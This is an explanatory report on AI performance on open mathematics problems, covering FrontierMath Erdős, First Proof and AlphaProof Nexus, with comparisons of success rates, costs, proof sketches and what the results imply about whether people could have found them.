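Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős, a test published on 1 September 2026, to avoid the problems that Tao had described. It consists of 68 conjectures covering 65 of the numbered problems on Bloom's website. The list is public, so failures count as well as successes.

Bloom chose the problems from those still open. He required that a solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He estimated that by August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. He had previously criticized using his website to test AI, because many of its problems were obscure and had easy solutions.

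A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Google DeepMind's public collection supplied 50 of the formal statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, none later than 2022.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the GPT-6 Astra run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

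#### More attempts at the same problems

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. These do not count towards its score, but they brought its total of solved conjectures to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists how often each attempt succeeded.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
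| 74 | Colouring graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of two members of a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Most of the other 63 conjectures received two to five attempts, and none was solved.

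Erdős described problem 1, which dates from 1931, as perhaps his first serious problem. The 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8}, counting the empty one, all have different sums. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*.

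Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. A graph is a collection of points with edges joining some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points. The case *k* = 3 is easy because, with more than *n*/2 edges, two must share a point, and those two edges form the only tree with three points.

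For the general case, GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the ways to list all the points in order and then choose a point joined to the first one by an edge. If the graph has *m* edges, there are 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways. Induction on the tree shows that if the graph does not contain the tree, there are at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. So *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2, which is the conjecture. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant, although specialists had proved only special cases in more than 60 years.

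#### Why 17 problems fell so soon

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including the five GPT-6 Astra had solved in Epoch AI's tests, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's October release.

The model behind that release was not public and was probably much stronger than GPT-6 Astra. It also did not have to produce a Lean proof within a fixed budget, which can be very difficult. Epoch AI points out that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Mathlib lacked a theorem that the paper could cite. A larger budget for finding the arguments is a less likely explanation. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours of ChatGPT Pro is worth between $100 and $1,000, which is not far from Epoch AI's limit.

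The 3% score therefore accurately measured one public model under strict rules, but it was a poor guide to what the strongest systems could do a month later. Scores for newer models will be harder to interpret because their training data may include the solutions. This was not possible for the models Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October, whose training data ended in June or earlier. Epoch AI plans to compare future models on the problems that were unsolved when their training data ended.

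### First Proof

To avoid published answers, each round of First Proof uses ten problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never posted online. Every problem is therefore known to be solvable, and the contributors know how difficult it was.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the first round, in February 2026, gave entrants a week to work on ten problems. The organizers ran their own tests with public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, the models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two to be correct.

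OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI thought the model might have solved five, but The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers prompted it along the way and did not keep clear records. It is therefore hard to know how much the model contributed to the success, which matters because the rules did not allow people to contribute mathematical ideas.

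In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty experts reviewed 39 answers without knowing which system had written them, and each answer had two or three reviewers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Tao puts the cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

The increase from two solved problems to seven in a few months is large, but the rounds used different problems and rules. The seven is also a combined total for four systems, so each may have solved fewer.

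### Comparing the rates

| Test | Solved | Rate | Problems | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | OpenAI's own list | A full solution or substantial progress |
| OpenAI, full solutions only | About 234 of 4,000 | 5.9% | The same list | A full solution |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | Erdős problems that people had already stated in Lean | A Lean proof |
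| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | Bloom's selection | A Lean proof for at most $300 |
| First Proof, second round | 7 of 10 | 70% | Solved but unpublished research problems | Experts' approval of at least one of four answers |

AlphaProof Nexus tried every statement available, including easy and obscure ones, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the numbered problems it worked on to be unambiguously solved. GPT-6 Astra was given problems that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty. The table therefore doesn't show that the two systems were about equally good, or that OpenAI's October model was three times better than either.

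The October model may have done better on Bloom's difficult problems than on its whole list. If most of the 12 solutions from outside Epoch AI came from that model, it solved roughly a sixth of the 68 problems, compared with 9.3% overall. Bloom's problems are well defined and mostly in subjects that suit language models, so a famous problem is not always harder for a model than an obscure one.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If GPT-6 Astra's chance of success were the same for every problem, any value between about 0.4% and 10% could plausibly have produced two successes in 68 attempts. That range includes every other rate in the table except First Proof's.

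Costs are slightly easier to compare, as long as they include failures. If AlphaProof Nexus's failures cost about $300 each, like its successes, each success cost roughly $12,000 in total, close to the $10,000 for GPT-6 Astra. On the same assumption, OpenAI's October results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 each, using the range Leech and colleagues suggest. These estimates are rough because a failed attempt can easily cost more than a successful one, and they exclude the cost of training the models.

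### What low rates and low costs imply for human-unreachability

A system that solves 9% of a long list of problems will tend to solve the easiest ones. Some of those may have been unsolved only because they were neglected, as many Erdős problems were. Trying thousands of problems is a good way to find neglected ones, so when the success rate is low, any single result is weaker evidence that people could not have found it.

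Comparing the AI with people would require people's success rate on the same list, which nobody has measured. People had solved none of the 4,000 problems, but only because the list excluded any they had already solved. A better test would count how many of these problems mathematicians would have solved without AI, given similar resources.

The low cost is evidence of a system's ability when people are known to have put more work into the same problem. Ten thousand dollars pays for a month or two of a researcher's time, and specialists had spent far more than that on the Erdős–Sós conjecture. For an obscure problem that no one had studied for even a month, the low cost is very little evidence.

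GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so its success was not luck. Its four successful attempts at problem 126 produced three distinct proofs, all elementary and fairly short. Since several short proofs exist, people could probably have solved the problem too, even though Erdős had asked about it on several occasions.

The case that humans could not have reached the October results is stronger for the group than for most of the results individually. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the total was at most about $4 million, enough to pay 40 mathematicians $100,000 each for one year. To match the model, each of them would have to solve about six open problems completely in that year, many of them outside their own field.
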